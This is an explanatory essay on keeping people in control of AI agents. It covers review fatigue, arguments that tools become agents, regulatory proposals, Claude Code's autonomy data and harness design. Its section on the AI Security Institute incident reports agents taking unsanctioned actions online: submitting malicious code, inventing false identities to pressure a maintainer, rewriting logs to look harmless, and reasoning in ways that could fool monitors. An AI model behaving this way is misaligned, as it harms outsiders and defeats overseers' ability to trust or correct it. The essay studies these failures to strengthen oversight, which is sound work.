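*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that the proof depends on only Lean's three standard axioms, so it contains no hidden assumptions. Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, so Claude helped to check a proof it had helped to find. This is less worrying than it sounds, because the checkers are fixed programs that anyone can run.

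Mathematicians therefore judged the proof without reading it. If it had contained a false step, the checkers would have rejected it, and so would the mathematicians. By the test for judging, they judged it better than an expert could have by reading it.

People still had to check that the statement was the right one, but they no longer had to check the proof themselves. If Mathlib's version of the hypothesis had been subtly wrong, every checker could have accepted a proof of the wrong theorem. But an expert can read the statement, and its wording did not depend on who or what produced the proof.

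People can also know that an answer is correct without understanding it. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the proof in ordinary mathematical language, with help from several AI models. The version of 22 November was 265 pages long and still rested on 13 hypotheses that it did not prove outright. By then, a mathematician could be certain that the result was true without being able to explain why.

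Few answers are as easy to check as a formal proof. A proof checker needs an exact question and fixed rules for what counts as a correct step, and nobody can state a medical treatment or an economic policy in that form. Claude Code's automatic check differs from a proof checker because it uses one AI model to judge another's command, and that judgment can be wrong. The reviewing model may also make the same mistakes as the agent it reviews if both learned from similar data.

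### Remedies for poor review

For answers that people still have to judge themselves, Mitchell and colleagues propose a long list of remedies, which they sort into six kinds.

| Kind of remedy | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | Users record their own view before they see the AI's, choose whether to see it at all, or say what would change their mind |
| Better decisions to review | Agents ask only about actions that need human judgement, and show related changes together |
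| Monitoring the reviewer | Software tracks whether people spend less time on each review, or plants known errors to see if they notice |
| Training | Users regularly do the task without AI and learn which errors to expect |
| Scheduling | Employers enforce breaks, rotate tasks and split long jobs between people |
| Job design | Reviewers know the subject, do not profit from approving, and have no targets that reward speed |

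Mitchell and colleagues do not test these remedies and think none would be enough by itself. Some of the ideas are new, such as tracking whether reviewers ask for less information as the stakes rise. Others have precedents elsewhere, such as airport security software that adds fake weapons to X-rays of luggage to test screeners.

The best direct evidence for a remedy comes from a later trial with doctors, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 72 doctors trained to use AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and put deliberate errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others,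 with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9.

The traffic light was based on the average rating from three other AI models. The doctors made better decisions partly because AI ratings showed them which recommendations to doubt. This may be the most practical way to direct human attention, but it makes the reviewer depend on AI for the warning as well as the answer, and an error that all three models missed would get a green light.

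The evidence for training and explanations is weaker. The doctors in the 2025 trial still followed bad advice after 20 hours of training in how to use AI critically, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it can't show how much the training helped. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from showing people explanations or the AI's confidence. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that friction can reduce overreliance, but that users may dislike systems that add it.

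They also answer the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for its user to evaluate, while an agent's user has to authorise a series of actions as they unfold, which takes far more attention. Berger and colleagues looked at three studies that recorded each decision separately and found that people did learn to follow a better AI when they had useful signals to learn from. This is a kind of adaptation, but learning to follow a good AI is different from learning to catch its rare mistakes.

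Planting errors is one of the few remedies that would measure *d* directly, and it would give reviewers something to find. Bainbridge warned in 1983 that if designers made a computer fail more often for a similar purpose, operators would stop trusting it. Telling reviewers that somebody planted the errors might avoid this. She also suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, which resembles Mitchell and colleagues' proposal that users regularly work without AI. This would maintain their skills but use up some of the time the tool was supposed to save.

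## Whether people will be kept in the path

The fourth premise is that people will stay between AI systems and the world despite competitive pressure. Careful review and remedies such as regular practice without AI take time, and a company that pays for that time has to compete with companies that don't.

Karnofsky wrote in 2012 that a tool-AGI "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work". The fullest case against this forecast is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a 2016 essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen. Gwern argues that agents will displace tools because agents don't have to wait for people, and because a system that can choose what to look at, compute and try will give better answers.

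### The time people take

Gwern's economic argument starts from the premise that people want results. Someone who asks for directions wants to be at the destination, preferably without driving, and an investor wants a profit rather than excellent advice about which stock to hold for the next few microseconds. An agent takes the last step, which a tool leaves to its user.

The user's step also limits how fast everything else can go. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the limit. If people take a share *h* of the time a process needs, and the AI's part becomes *k* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

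1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*)

This factor stays below 1/*h* however large *k* gets. The limit on the speed-up is 2 if people take half the time, and 10 if they take a tenth. Gwern's example is a trading program whose human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision. Improving the program could not make decisions more than twice as fast, and a competitor without an overseer would not have this limit.

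The gain from removing the person therefore grows as the AI improves. Suppose a job takes ten hours, and a person spends one of them checking it.

| Speed of the AI | Time with the person | Time without the person | Speed-up from removing the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 10 hours | 9 hours | 1.1 times |
| 10 times faster | 1.9 hours | 0.9 hours | 2.1 times |
| 100 times faster | 1.09 hours | 0.09 hours | 12 times |

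The person works at the same speed in every row. Removing the person's check saves little time at first, but once the AI is 100 times faster, the check takes up over nine tenths of the total time. Gwern adds that a company might then replace the person even with an AI that was worse in many respects, as long as it was cheaper or faster.

But Amdahl's law measures only time. A clinical trial that runs for three years is barely delayed if a doctor takes a day to read the results. People can also check less often. If the person in the last row checked one job in ten, the average job would take 0.19 hours, and removing the remaining checks would only about halve that. So faster AI gives companies a reason to reduce human review, but not always to eliminate it.

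High-frequency traders no longer have a person approve each order. If a program chooses an order in a microsecond and a person takes one second to approve it, the approval accounts for 99.9999 per cent of the delay.

Yudkowsky had mentioned this kind of trading in his 2012 reply to Karnofsky, along with more ordinary software that acts without approval. Computers reallocate memory this way, and cars adjust the fuel mix and correct skids. Factories use robots that move by themselves, rather than workers wearing bracelets whose blinking lights suggest each movement. Yudkowsky thought people overestimate how much software works by making suggestions, because they notice the programs they interact with and overlook the rest. He argued that in most cases human advice costs too much or adds too little.

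His examples make it hard to argue that software normally needs a person's approval before it acts. They are weaker evidence about important decisions, since engineers can test a car's stability control at length before anyone relies on it. Karnofsky predicted that people would connect software to the world only once they were very confident it was safe, and stability control fits that prediction.

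Competition may not leave people enough time to become confident in the systems. Gwern describes how the US Air Force struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its growing fleet of drones. The military had insisted that a human would always make the decision, but by 2019, according to Gwern, the Pentagon was discussing in its papers autonomous weapons whose actions people could only audit afterwards. He accepts that regulation, unusual situations and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents in some places, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

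### Choosing what to look at, compute and try

Gwern gives more weight to his argument about intelligence. A program that can choose its examples may need far fewer of them than one that learns from a fixed set of data. Suppose a program has to find a material's melting point, which lies between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to the nearest degree. It needs only ten tests if it always tests the midpoint of the remaining range, because 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024, but roughly 1,000 if the temperatures are random.

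Gwern finds similar gains at several levels:

- While it works on an answer, a neural network can choose which parts of the input to concentrate on and how long to keep computing.
- During training, a program can choose which examples to learn from and how much to adjust the network after each one.
- Another program can choose the design of the network itself.
- A finished system can run experiments in the world and learn from the results.

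The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict moves from human games. Gwern calls this version, which played like a professional, a tool AI. AlphaGo became superhuman only after playing against itself, which let it explore positions that were not in those games. Go programs trained only on human games can also have serious trouble with certain terrible strategies, because good players never use them and the programs have never seen how to respond.

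YouTube made a similar gain when it replaced a recommendation system that predicted which video a user would watch next with one that learned from rewards and took account of the later effects of each recommendation. One of the researchers called the change YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years, and said it could "lead the users toward a different state". Consequence-invariant training, the basis of the Scientist AI, would rule out this kind of reward, so a company that trained its systems this way would have to give up such gains.

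But most of the choices on Gwern's list happen inside a computer. A network that chooses where to look in a photograph changes nothing outside it. AlphaGo played against itself in a simulation, and could then display its chosen move for a person to play. Only experiments in the world conflict with human mediation, and even then a person can approve each one. The argument about intelligence therefore strongly supports systems that make choices, but gives less support to letting them act without people.

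The case for taking people out of the path is strongest where learning takes many quick attempts at the real task. Gwern's example is a robot arm that has to grip an object. Random movements almost never succeed, so the robot can learn almost nothing from a collection of them. It has to try its best guess, improve it and try again, and it would learn very slowly if a person had to approve every attempt.

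### An agent that imitates a tool

Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent is never worse than the best tool. Adding options to a set can't lower the score of the best one, and an agent has all of a tool's options plus the option to act. The agent can do better than the tool where acting helps, and match it elsewhere by only answering.

Gwern states that the proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn where acting is useless, and is used long enough to make up what it loses by experimenting. Suppose an agent loses 5,000 points while it learns which actions work, then gains 10 more points per task than a tool would. It needs 500 tasks to catch up, so the tool is the better choice for a job of 100 tasks. In a nuclear power station, an agent might never make up the loss from a single mistake.

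The proof also compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, but developers have to choose between systems they can build. Gwern concedes that agents are harder to build and can need much more computing power to train, although he expects them to perform better eventually. He also notes that somebody could accept the proof and still believe that agents and tools are equally intelligent, since it shows only that agents are never worse.

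The comparison leaves out one advantage of tools. An agent that refrains from acting may give the same answers as a tool, but its users have to trust it to keep refraining. They don't need that trust if the system has no means of acting. This advantage is smaller when somebody can easily give the system those means.

### From a planner to an agent in one line

Giving a current language model the means to act takes very little work. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes five levels of autonomy and illustrates each with a line or so of code.

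| Level | What the model controls | Example code |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | `print_llm_output(llm_response)` |
| Router | Which path the program takes | `if llm_decision(): path_a() else: path_b()` |
| Tool call | Which function runs, and with what input | `run_function(llm_chosen_tool, llm_chosen_args)` |
| Multi-step agent | Whether to continue, and what to do next | `while should_continue(): execute_next_step()` |
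| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | `create_code(user_request); execute()` |

The simple processor is a tool in Karnofsky's sense because it prints an answer and stops. If a programmer replaces `print_llm_output` with `run_function`, the same model can send an email that it could previously only draft. The program also needs access to a mail account, which the account's owner can grant in a minute. Tallinn had this sort of conversion in mind when he described his "master" program.

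### Only pixels on a screen

If the technology doesn't keep people between an AI and its effects on the world, a law or an international agreement might. Steven Byrnes's *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* (2019) suggested a rule that an AGI may do nothing except put pixels on a screen. He was replying to Gwern's argument that no agreement against agents would last because tools are too uncompetitive.

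Byrnes thought people would eventually have to agree on a limit, because however powerful a safe design is, somebody will be tempted to try a more powerful and less safe one. He concluded that the limit should go where it is easiest to enforce. If society allowed agents that were cautious or asked permission, inspectors would have to decide how cautious was cautious enough, and a rogue employee might only need to switch off the code that asked. Byrnes expected a tool to be harder to convert into an agent, though probably not by much, and he thought outside auditors had at least a chance of verifying that a system only displayed information. People could use a tool's advice to build better tools, so a rule allowing only tools would not have to stop progress.

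The rule would forbid action only by general systems that model the world. Narrow robots and automated systems could carry on, although Byrnes wasn't sure where to draw the line. People would lose every benefit that depends on a general system acting directly, including small ones. When a reader asked about an assistant like Siri that could call an ambulance on request, Byrnes said he would count it as an agent. He assumed that developers had already learned to build honest tools that don't manipulate people. He did not claim that his rule would be easy to enforce or would remove every danger.

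Commenters on the post doubted that the rule would work. One said people could technically remain in the loop without making much difference. The same commenter imagined a government or company that had profited from upgrading its AI step by step. If somebody objected that the next upgrade would create an AGI, it would do all it could to argue that the system was still narrow, and nobody could point to a clear line between narrow AI and AGI. Another objected to the word "only", since a computer also changes the electromagnetic field around the monitor and the brain of the person reading it.

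Byrnes answered the technical objections by saying that he was assuming a safe tool. He agreed that asking which rule was easier to enforce would be pointless if nobody could enforce either. In 2022 he added a note saying that the post was old, had some errors and certainly did not reflect his current thinking, but he didn't identify the errors.

A second program could easily convert the tool by reading the screen and carrying out whatever appeared there, while the AGI still produced only pixels. The rule is therefore less simple than it looks, because auditors would also have to inspect everything that reads the screen.

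### Making autonomy expensive

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) would try to keep developers from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system, which is how he defines AGI. He would allow, with regulation, a self-driving car, which is autonomous but narrow, and a highly intelligent system that answers questions on any subject but takes no action.

He would do this partly through the law on damages. In *How to not build AGI*, he proposes strict liability for anyone who creates or operates a system with all three properties. They would have to pay for the harm it caused even without proof that they had been careless. Liability would be joint and several, so a victim could recover the whole sum from any one of the responsible companies. In some cases, individuals could face criminal charges. Developers would face ordinary liability instead if they showed that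 their system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable.

This approach may handle conversion better than Byrnes's rule. If a customer connected a passive system to a bank account and the system did damage, the developer might have to pay too, so it would have a reason to prevent such connections. Much would depend on how courts decided who had created the dangerous system.

Aguirre would also set hard limits on computing power to prevent superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability. Companies would report any model that used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations in training and use, or ran at more than 10<sup>18</sup> a second. No model could exceed 10<sup>27</sup> operations in total or 10<sup>20</sup> a second, a speed at which it would take 116 days to reach the total. The limits would apply to tools as well as agents.

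A standards body would define how to count the operations, and a regulator, probably a new agency, would collect the reports and license systems according to their capability. Security features built into the chips could do some of the checking. They could reveal a chip's location, stop it from connecting to unapproved chips, or shut it down when its licence ran out. Aguirre expects verification to involve only a handful of large companies, because so few make and run this hardware. The United States and China would both have to agree. In his appendixes, Aguirre adds an international agency that could lower the limits as algorithms improved, or raise them if developers could guarantee safety.

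Inspectors would also need a way to measure autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable a system is, and points out that existing tests mostly measure capability. Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue developers "autonomy certificates" describing how their agents behave.

Aguirre admits that his plan has drawbacks. The limits on computing would become harder to maintain as chips got cheaper, and better algorithms might make the limits irrelevant. He expects objections about privacy and surveillance. In *Keep The Future Human* he also accepts that some cures would arrive later, and calls this "a real cost", though he thinks people might lose surprisingly little overall.

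Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, returned to the subject in 2026 with an essay series called *A Better Path*. The institute's podcast episode about the series, *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements (with Anthony Aguirre)* (2026), covers what he sees as races for people's attention and attachment, for automation and for superintelligence. He argues that companies should build tools for particular purposes, under meaningful human control.

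An announcement of the series, reposted on the blog Donline (2026), outlines how this would work. Limits on computing would close the path to superintelligence. Other agents would remain legal, but rules on responsibility would give companies a financial reason to prefer controllable tools, and oversight requirements would rise with a system's capability and risk. The announcement also describes tool AI as economically competitive, which Gwern disputes. If Gwern is right, tools will compete only where the law makes companies pay for the risks their agents create.

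### A ban on full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should build fully autonomous agents, the last level in their table. They define these as systems that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. At the four lower levels, developers control which code an agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from communicating with outsiders. An agent that writes new code could create security holes that its developers never foresaw.

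They also describe how an outsider who hijacks an agent can instruct it to send out confidential information, use that information to damage the victim's reputation or finances, and then search it for more people to attack.

A false alarm in 1980 has been cited to show the value of human control. American computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way, and bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared several independent warning systems and discovered the error. Someone who approves an agent's commands often has no such independent evidence, only the agent's own account.

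Mitchell and colleagues base their claim that risk rises with autonomy on published statements about agents, which they sorted by the value at stake, such as safety, privacy or efficiency. They did not measure how often agents at each level cause harm. They call for reliable ways to override agents and new methods of verifying that agents stay within their limits, but they do not say who would enforce the ban. They think little would be lost under the ban, because they find no clear benefit in full autonomy. They accept that some autonomy makes agents more helpful. They also acknowledge that supporters of AGI hope it will help with problems like climate change and hunger, but they think people should keep some control over AGI too.

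The ban would not preserve human mediation, because an agent at the third level can send a payment without a person deciding on it if a developer wrote a function for doing so. The ban might also cover programming agents, which are already popular and routinely write and run new code. Whether they violate it depends on how well their limits hold.

### What users have handed over

The record since 2012 supports part of Karnofsky's forecast. The first AI systems that could discuss almost any subject were chatbots, which are tools in his sense. But developers soon gave the same models ways to act, as Gwern had predicted. Some had wanted autonomy from the start. The Future of Life Institute points out that OpenAI's definition of AGI includes the words "highly autonomous".

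The best data come from programming. Anthropic reports that the share of projects showing coding-agent activity on GitHub, a code-sharing site, has more than doubled since late 2025. Users of its agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

These users have also been giving the agent more freedom. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that in the longest sessions, the time Claude Code worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. The increase was smooth across model releases, so better models are probably not the whole explanation. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports, from the same study, that people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run without asking for approval about 20 per cent of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent.

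Anthropic describes this as trust building steadily, but notes that some people may just have been learning to set up Claude Code the way they had always wanted, since by default it asked for approval of every action. The study also suggests that users allow the agent less freedom than it could handle. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, had estimated that a Claude model could manage tasks that would take a person about five hours. That figure measures task difficulty rather than how long the model runs, so it is only roughly comparable with the 45 minutes.

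In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default for Claude Code on most individual and team plans so that an automatic check, instead of the user, decides whether to approve each action. Many users had already stopped reviewing actions. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off, and 62 per cent of users had at some point either switched them off or told Claude Code to stop asking about commands.

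Speed was one reason for the change. Among business customers who adopted the automatic check, those who used it completed about 25 per cent more pieces of code. If the whole difference came from not waiting for people, Amdahl's law implies that waiting had taken up a fifth of the time, since 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25. But more productive users may have adopted the automatic check sooner, which would make the true effect smaller.

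Safety was the other reason. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged and looked for serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting records from a live database. It found such harm in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions where people approved the actions, and in 2.4 per cent of those with the automatic check. An AI model graded the sessions, and people may choose different settings for riskier work, so this is weaker evidence than the experiment with planted commands, but both results favour the automatic check.

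Gwern had made a similar point about airline pilots. Human error now causes most accidents, he wrote, so it is unclear whether having a pilot makes a flight safer. Accident figures alone can't settle this, because they leave out the accidents that pilots prevent.

Karnofsky expected people to drop a review step once experience showed that the process worked. At Anthropic, a large part of the case for dropping it was that the reviewers were not doing their job. The third and fourth premises are therefore connected. If people approve almost everything, keeping them takes time and adds little safety, and a company can remove them and reasonably claim to have made its product safer.

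People have kept some roles, often because of trust or fear of liability. Anthropic delayed switching its large corporate customers to the automatic check to give their administrators time to review the change. At Adobe, agents build and verify web pages for more than 90 countries, and engineers then review the finished code. Nuro, a self-driving car company, runs research agents overnight and has people review the results in the morning. Claude Code is still barred from some actions in the new mode, such as sending a company's secrets to an outside address. A user who wants such an action taken has to leave the mode or run the command personally.

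These examples fit a weaker version of the fourth premise, in which people choose the task and judge the finished work but no longer approve the steps in between. This arrangement suits code that a team can test before anyone uses it. It gives less protection when a step does irreversible harm, because the review comes too late.

The law has been a less reliable barrier to removing people. Before the SCHUFA ruling, lenders followed credit scores in almost all cases despite Article 22 of the GDPR, and California now lets cars carry passengers without a driver.

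When Claude Code changed, new sessions started with the automatic check unless the user had already chosen a different setting, so most users did not have to decide anything. Administrators can also choose for a whole organisation. Garner Health made the check the default for all 550 of its employees. Administrators can also switch it off for everyone and bring back the requests for approval.

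## What oversight becomes when systems act directly

When a company stops asking people to approve each step, it loses a check for mistakes, time for customers to reconsider, and employees who can refuse a request or answer for a decision. Suppose a man phones an airline to move his family's flight from Friday to Saturday. The clerk finds seats, reads out the price and waits for him to agree. Meanwhile, he may remember that they have to leave their hotel on Friday. The clerk can also refuse, for example if she doubts that he is allowed to change his sister's ticket. If the sister complains later, the airline can find an employee who knew what she was changing and chose to change it.

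An AI agent could handle the same request in seconds. The man would still choose the task, but he would have no time to reconsider, and nobody else could refuse it. Afterwards, the airline would have no employee who had knowingly made the change.

A tired approver provides little oversight. But besides approval, oversight includes noticing, correcting and answering for what a system has done, and people can do much of that without approving every step, as long as the software around the agent allows it.

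### One booking in seven stages

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, call this software the harness. It connects a model to the outside world, controls which tools the model can use and keeps the records. An agent is useful because people don't have to watch it, but the less they watch, the more depends on the harness. They call this the "reduced-supervision paradox". They propose following one action through seven stages: permission, action, trace, checkpoint, validation, recovery and contestation. One of their examples is an airline's service agent, so the family's booking can illustrate these stages.

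Permission concerns what the man authorised. When he told the agent "Move us to Saturday", he didn't say how much he would pay, whether he would accept a stopover, or whether he could speak for his sister. The agent's login may let it change all the tickets, but that doesn't show that he authorised it to do so.

The action is the step that changes something. The agent may look at dozens of flights, but it affects the family only when it cancels Friday's tickets and buys Saturday's.

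A trace should connect that command to the man's request and to the airline rule that allowed it. A log of commands may be enough for a programmer to find a bug, but the sister could not use it to learn why she is now flying on Saturday.

The checkpoint has to come before the purchase, when a pause like the clerk's matters most. It should show the exact flights, the final price, the people affected and any restrictions. Shi and DiFranzo think a question like "Shall I proceed?" may leave out too much. They also warn against asking at every step, which would bring back approval fatigue.

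Validation means checking the change against something other than the agent's own description of it, such as the airline's records of prices, seats and identities. A second copy of the same model, working from the same summary, may repeat the mistake. The checker must also be able to stop the change, since marking it as wrong afterwards doesn't help the family.

Whether a booking mistake can be undone depends on what has happened to the tickets. The agent can easily correct a basket of flights that nobody has paid for. If another passenger has already bought the Friday seats, the airline may only be able to offer compensation. Repeating a failed task does not undo the mistake, and could result in a second set of tickets.

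Contestation lets the man or his sister challenge the change and have somebody review it. The sister never used the agent and may learn of the change only at the airport. She needs a reference number for the change and the name of whoever is responsible for reviewing it, and the airline must have kept the evidence long enough for her to use.

These stages protect people only if they are connected. An airline could have detailed logs, a confirmation screen and a complaints office, and the sister's complaint could still fail because the office couldn't find the change she was complaining about. Shi and DiFranzo don't want all seven stages for every action, since a search for flights needs hardly any of them. They haven't tested whether the stages prevent harm.

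### An audit of public documents

Shi and DiFranzo used the stages to examine 63 public artifacts about AI agents, all released since 2020. Forty-six were research papers, and the rest included technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. They recorded how clearly a reader of each one could see that a function existed.

| Stage | What they looked for | Clearly visible | Partly visible | Unclear | Absent |
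|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Limits of the agent's authority | 17 | 38 | 8 | 0 |
| Action | Tools through which the agent acts | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Trace | Monitoring or records | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Checkpoint | A review placed before a consequential act | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| Validation | An independent checker | 4 | 36 | 20 | 2 |
| Recovery | A way to undo or repair effects | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
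| Contestation | A way to challenge an act and get a review | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

A row adds up to 62 when its function did not apply to one artifact. The "partly visible" column is large because the rules were strict. A statement that a human was in the loop counted as a clear checkpoint only if it specified when the person stepped in and for which actions. The only clear case of contestation came from a work on designing AI that people can challenge, and that work did not describe a working agent.

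Thirty artifacts clearly acknowledged that agents affect people other than their users, but few gave those people a procedure of their own. Shi and DiFranzo argue that detailed records can hide the problem. If a company records everything its agent does but gives nobody the power to intervene, users have to find and prove the errors themselves, often too late to prevent the damage.

The audit's sample and method limit what it can show. Shi and DiFranzo chose artifacts that described in some detail how agents run and showed at least one mechanism between the model and the world, which favours high counts for tools. Researchers writing about a new coding agent also have little reason to describe a complaints procedure. The same imbalance appeared among the 17 other artifacts, but that group is small. One person did most of the coding of the artifacts, and nobody independently repeated it. Most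 importantly, the audit measures only what outsiders can find out. Companies may have safeguards they don't publish, so the audit can't show how often agents in use lack these controls.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Software that acts without approval can do serious damage before people understand what is happening. This happened at Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, on 1 August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, described the failure in an order against the firm.

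According to Finance Magnates, a trade news outlet, the problem began in 2005, when Knight moved a section of code in its router, the program that sends orders to the market. The move left one of the router's functions defective, and years later the firm made a mistake when installing new code. On the morning of 1 August, while processing 212 customer orders, the router sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes. Knight traded over 397 million shares, was left with several billion dollars in unwanted positions, and lost more than $460 million.

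The router sent almost 1,500 orders a second for 45 minutes. A person approving one order a second, day and night, would have needed 46 days to approve them all. The loss averaged over $10 million a minute.

But speed doesn't explain why nobody acted earlier. According to the SEC, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 automated emails before the market opened that referred to the router and identified an error. The law firm WilmerHale explains in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* that Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, so staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

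Knight also had a tool for monitoring risk, but Quimbee's case summary, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, notes that the firm had not linked it to the order-entry system. Trading therefore did not stop automatically when Knight passed its own financial limits, and orders kept going out while the technology staff looked for the fault. In Shi and DiFranzo's terms, Knight had a trace but no working checkpoint. At the average rate of loss, an automatic halt set at a $10 million loss would have stopped trading after about a minute, whether or not anybody had read the emails.

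### The AI Security Institute's test

Knight's router could only send orders, so a limit on orders would have contained it. An AI agent can choose actions its operators never considered. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, found that agents it was testing had acted against real people.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which agents based on seven models tried to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. To measure what the models could do, AISI had given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

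In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and created false identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

The unsanctioned actions took place between 25 and 28 July. AISI noticed them on the 28th, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and it shut down all the runs within an hour of the alert. Detection was slow because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. When somebody challenged the agent's code, the agent also edited the public record of its earlier activity to make it look harmless, and a record is much less useful if the agent can rewrite it.

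The agent needed the maintainer's approval to get its code into the project, so in this one respect it still depended on a person's judgement. The maintainer, who had no part in the test, refused. AISI acknowledged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

AISI said that its own choices had partly enabled the behaviour. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and errors in some task instructions led agents to believe that they could not succeed within the rules. But agents in other runs behaved the same way when they had everything they needed.

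Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic called the use of false identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026). By contrast, Thallam's *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (2026) blames recent failures of this kind on faulty test environments, which long-established security standards could have prevented.

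A better test environment would have kept the agent away from the maintainer, but the agent's own behaviour would still matter wherever agents need internet access. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI's researchers replayed the incident with simulated responses. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. After 16 such edits, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers asked it directly, it usually stated that the attack would harm a real person. After they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

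Asking an agent whether an action is acceptable is therefore a poor check on what it will do. Reading its reasoning can also mislead. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. For instance, it took a file meant for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. They report that Anthropic concluded, about a similar incident, that its monitor would probably have failed to flag the model's actions because the faulty reasoning made them look justified.

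More than one model has this problem. In 100 simulated security challenges, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of samples, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, and the other six models in between 0 and 8 per cent. GPT-6 Astra usually wrote that the responses it received were fabricated, so it might act differently on the real internet. Anthropic's newer models almost never attacked, but they also suspected much more often that somebody was testing their alignment, so it is unclear how much they had improved. These results come from security challenges, where breaking into systems is part of the task, so they may not apply to agents with other tasks, such as booking flights.

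### Automatic checks and actions that people can undo

Knight needed a limit on its router, and AISI needed closer control of its network. Neither would have been much safer if an employee had approved every step. An automatic limit keeps working when a human reviewer would get tired, and a mistake matters less if somebody can reverse it.

As a rough example, suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful and causes a loss of 10,000. The average loss is then 10 per action.

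| Protection | Average loss per action |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| A tired reviewer who catches 5 per cent of harmful actions | 9.5 |
| An automatic check that catches 89 per cent | 1.1 |
| No check, but the company can undo 90 per cent of the damage | 1 |
| The automatic check and the ability to undo | 0.11 |

The 5 and 89 per cent rates come from Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, and the other numbers are invented. The last row assumes that harmful actions that get past the check are as easy to undo as the rest. They may be harder to undo, because damage the checker misses may also go unnoticed until it has spread.

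Shi and DiFranzo accept automatic checks for reversible, low-stakes actions, and want stronger checks as actions become harder to repair. They point out that undoing a command doesn't always undo its effects. A programmer can restore an old version of a file, but cannot recall a message that a customer has read or a release that other people have copied. When recovery is impossible, they think a company should say so in advance and put a stronger checkpoint before the action.

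If a person does the checking, what that person knows also matters. The maintainer who refused the malicious code was protecting his own project and didn't have to rely on the agent's description, but an employee who approves an agent's summary has neither advantage.

Most of AISI's planned changes are limits that work without anyone's approval. They include monitoring that can block an action during a test and finer controls on internet access. AISI's report adds that containment should not depend on the model choosing to stay within its boundaries.

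### Who answers for an act nobody chose

Although an automatic check can stop an action, it cannot be held responsible for one. People normally blame somebody for an act only if that person knew what they were doing and could have done otherwise. Nobody at Knight chose to send 4 million orders, and nobody at AISI told an agent to invent false identities. When a system causes harm and no person seems to have done anything that deserves the full blame, philosophers call it a responsibility gap.

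One way to close the gap is to hold people responsible for how a system is controlled instead of for each action it takes. The SEC charged Knight with breaking a rule that requires brokers with direct market access to have risk controls and supervisory procedures. The SEC did not have to find an employee who had intended the orders, because the firm was at fault for letting the router trade without adequate controls. WilmerHale reports that Knight agreed to pay $12 million.

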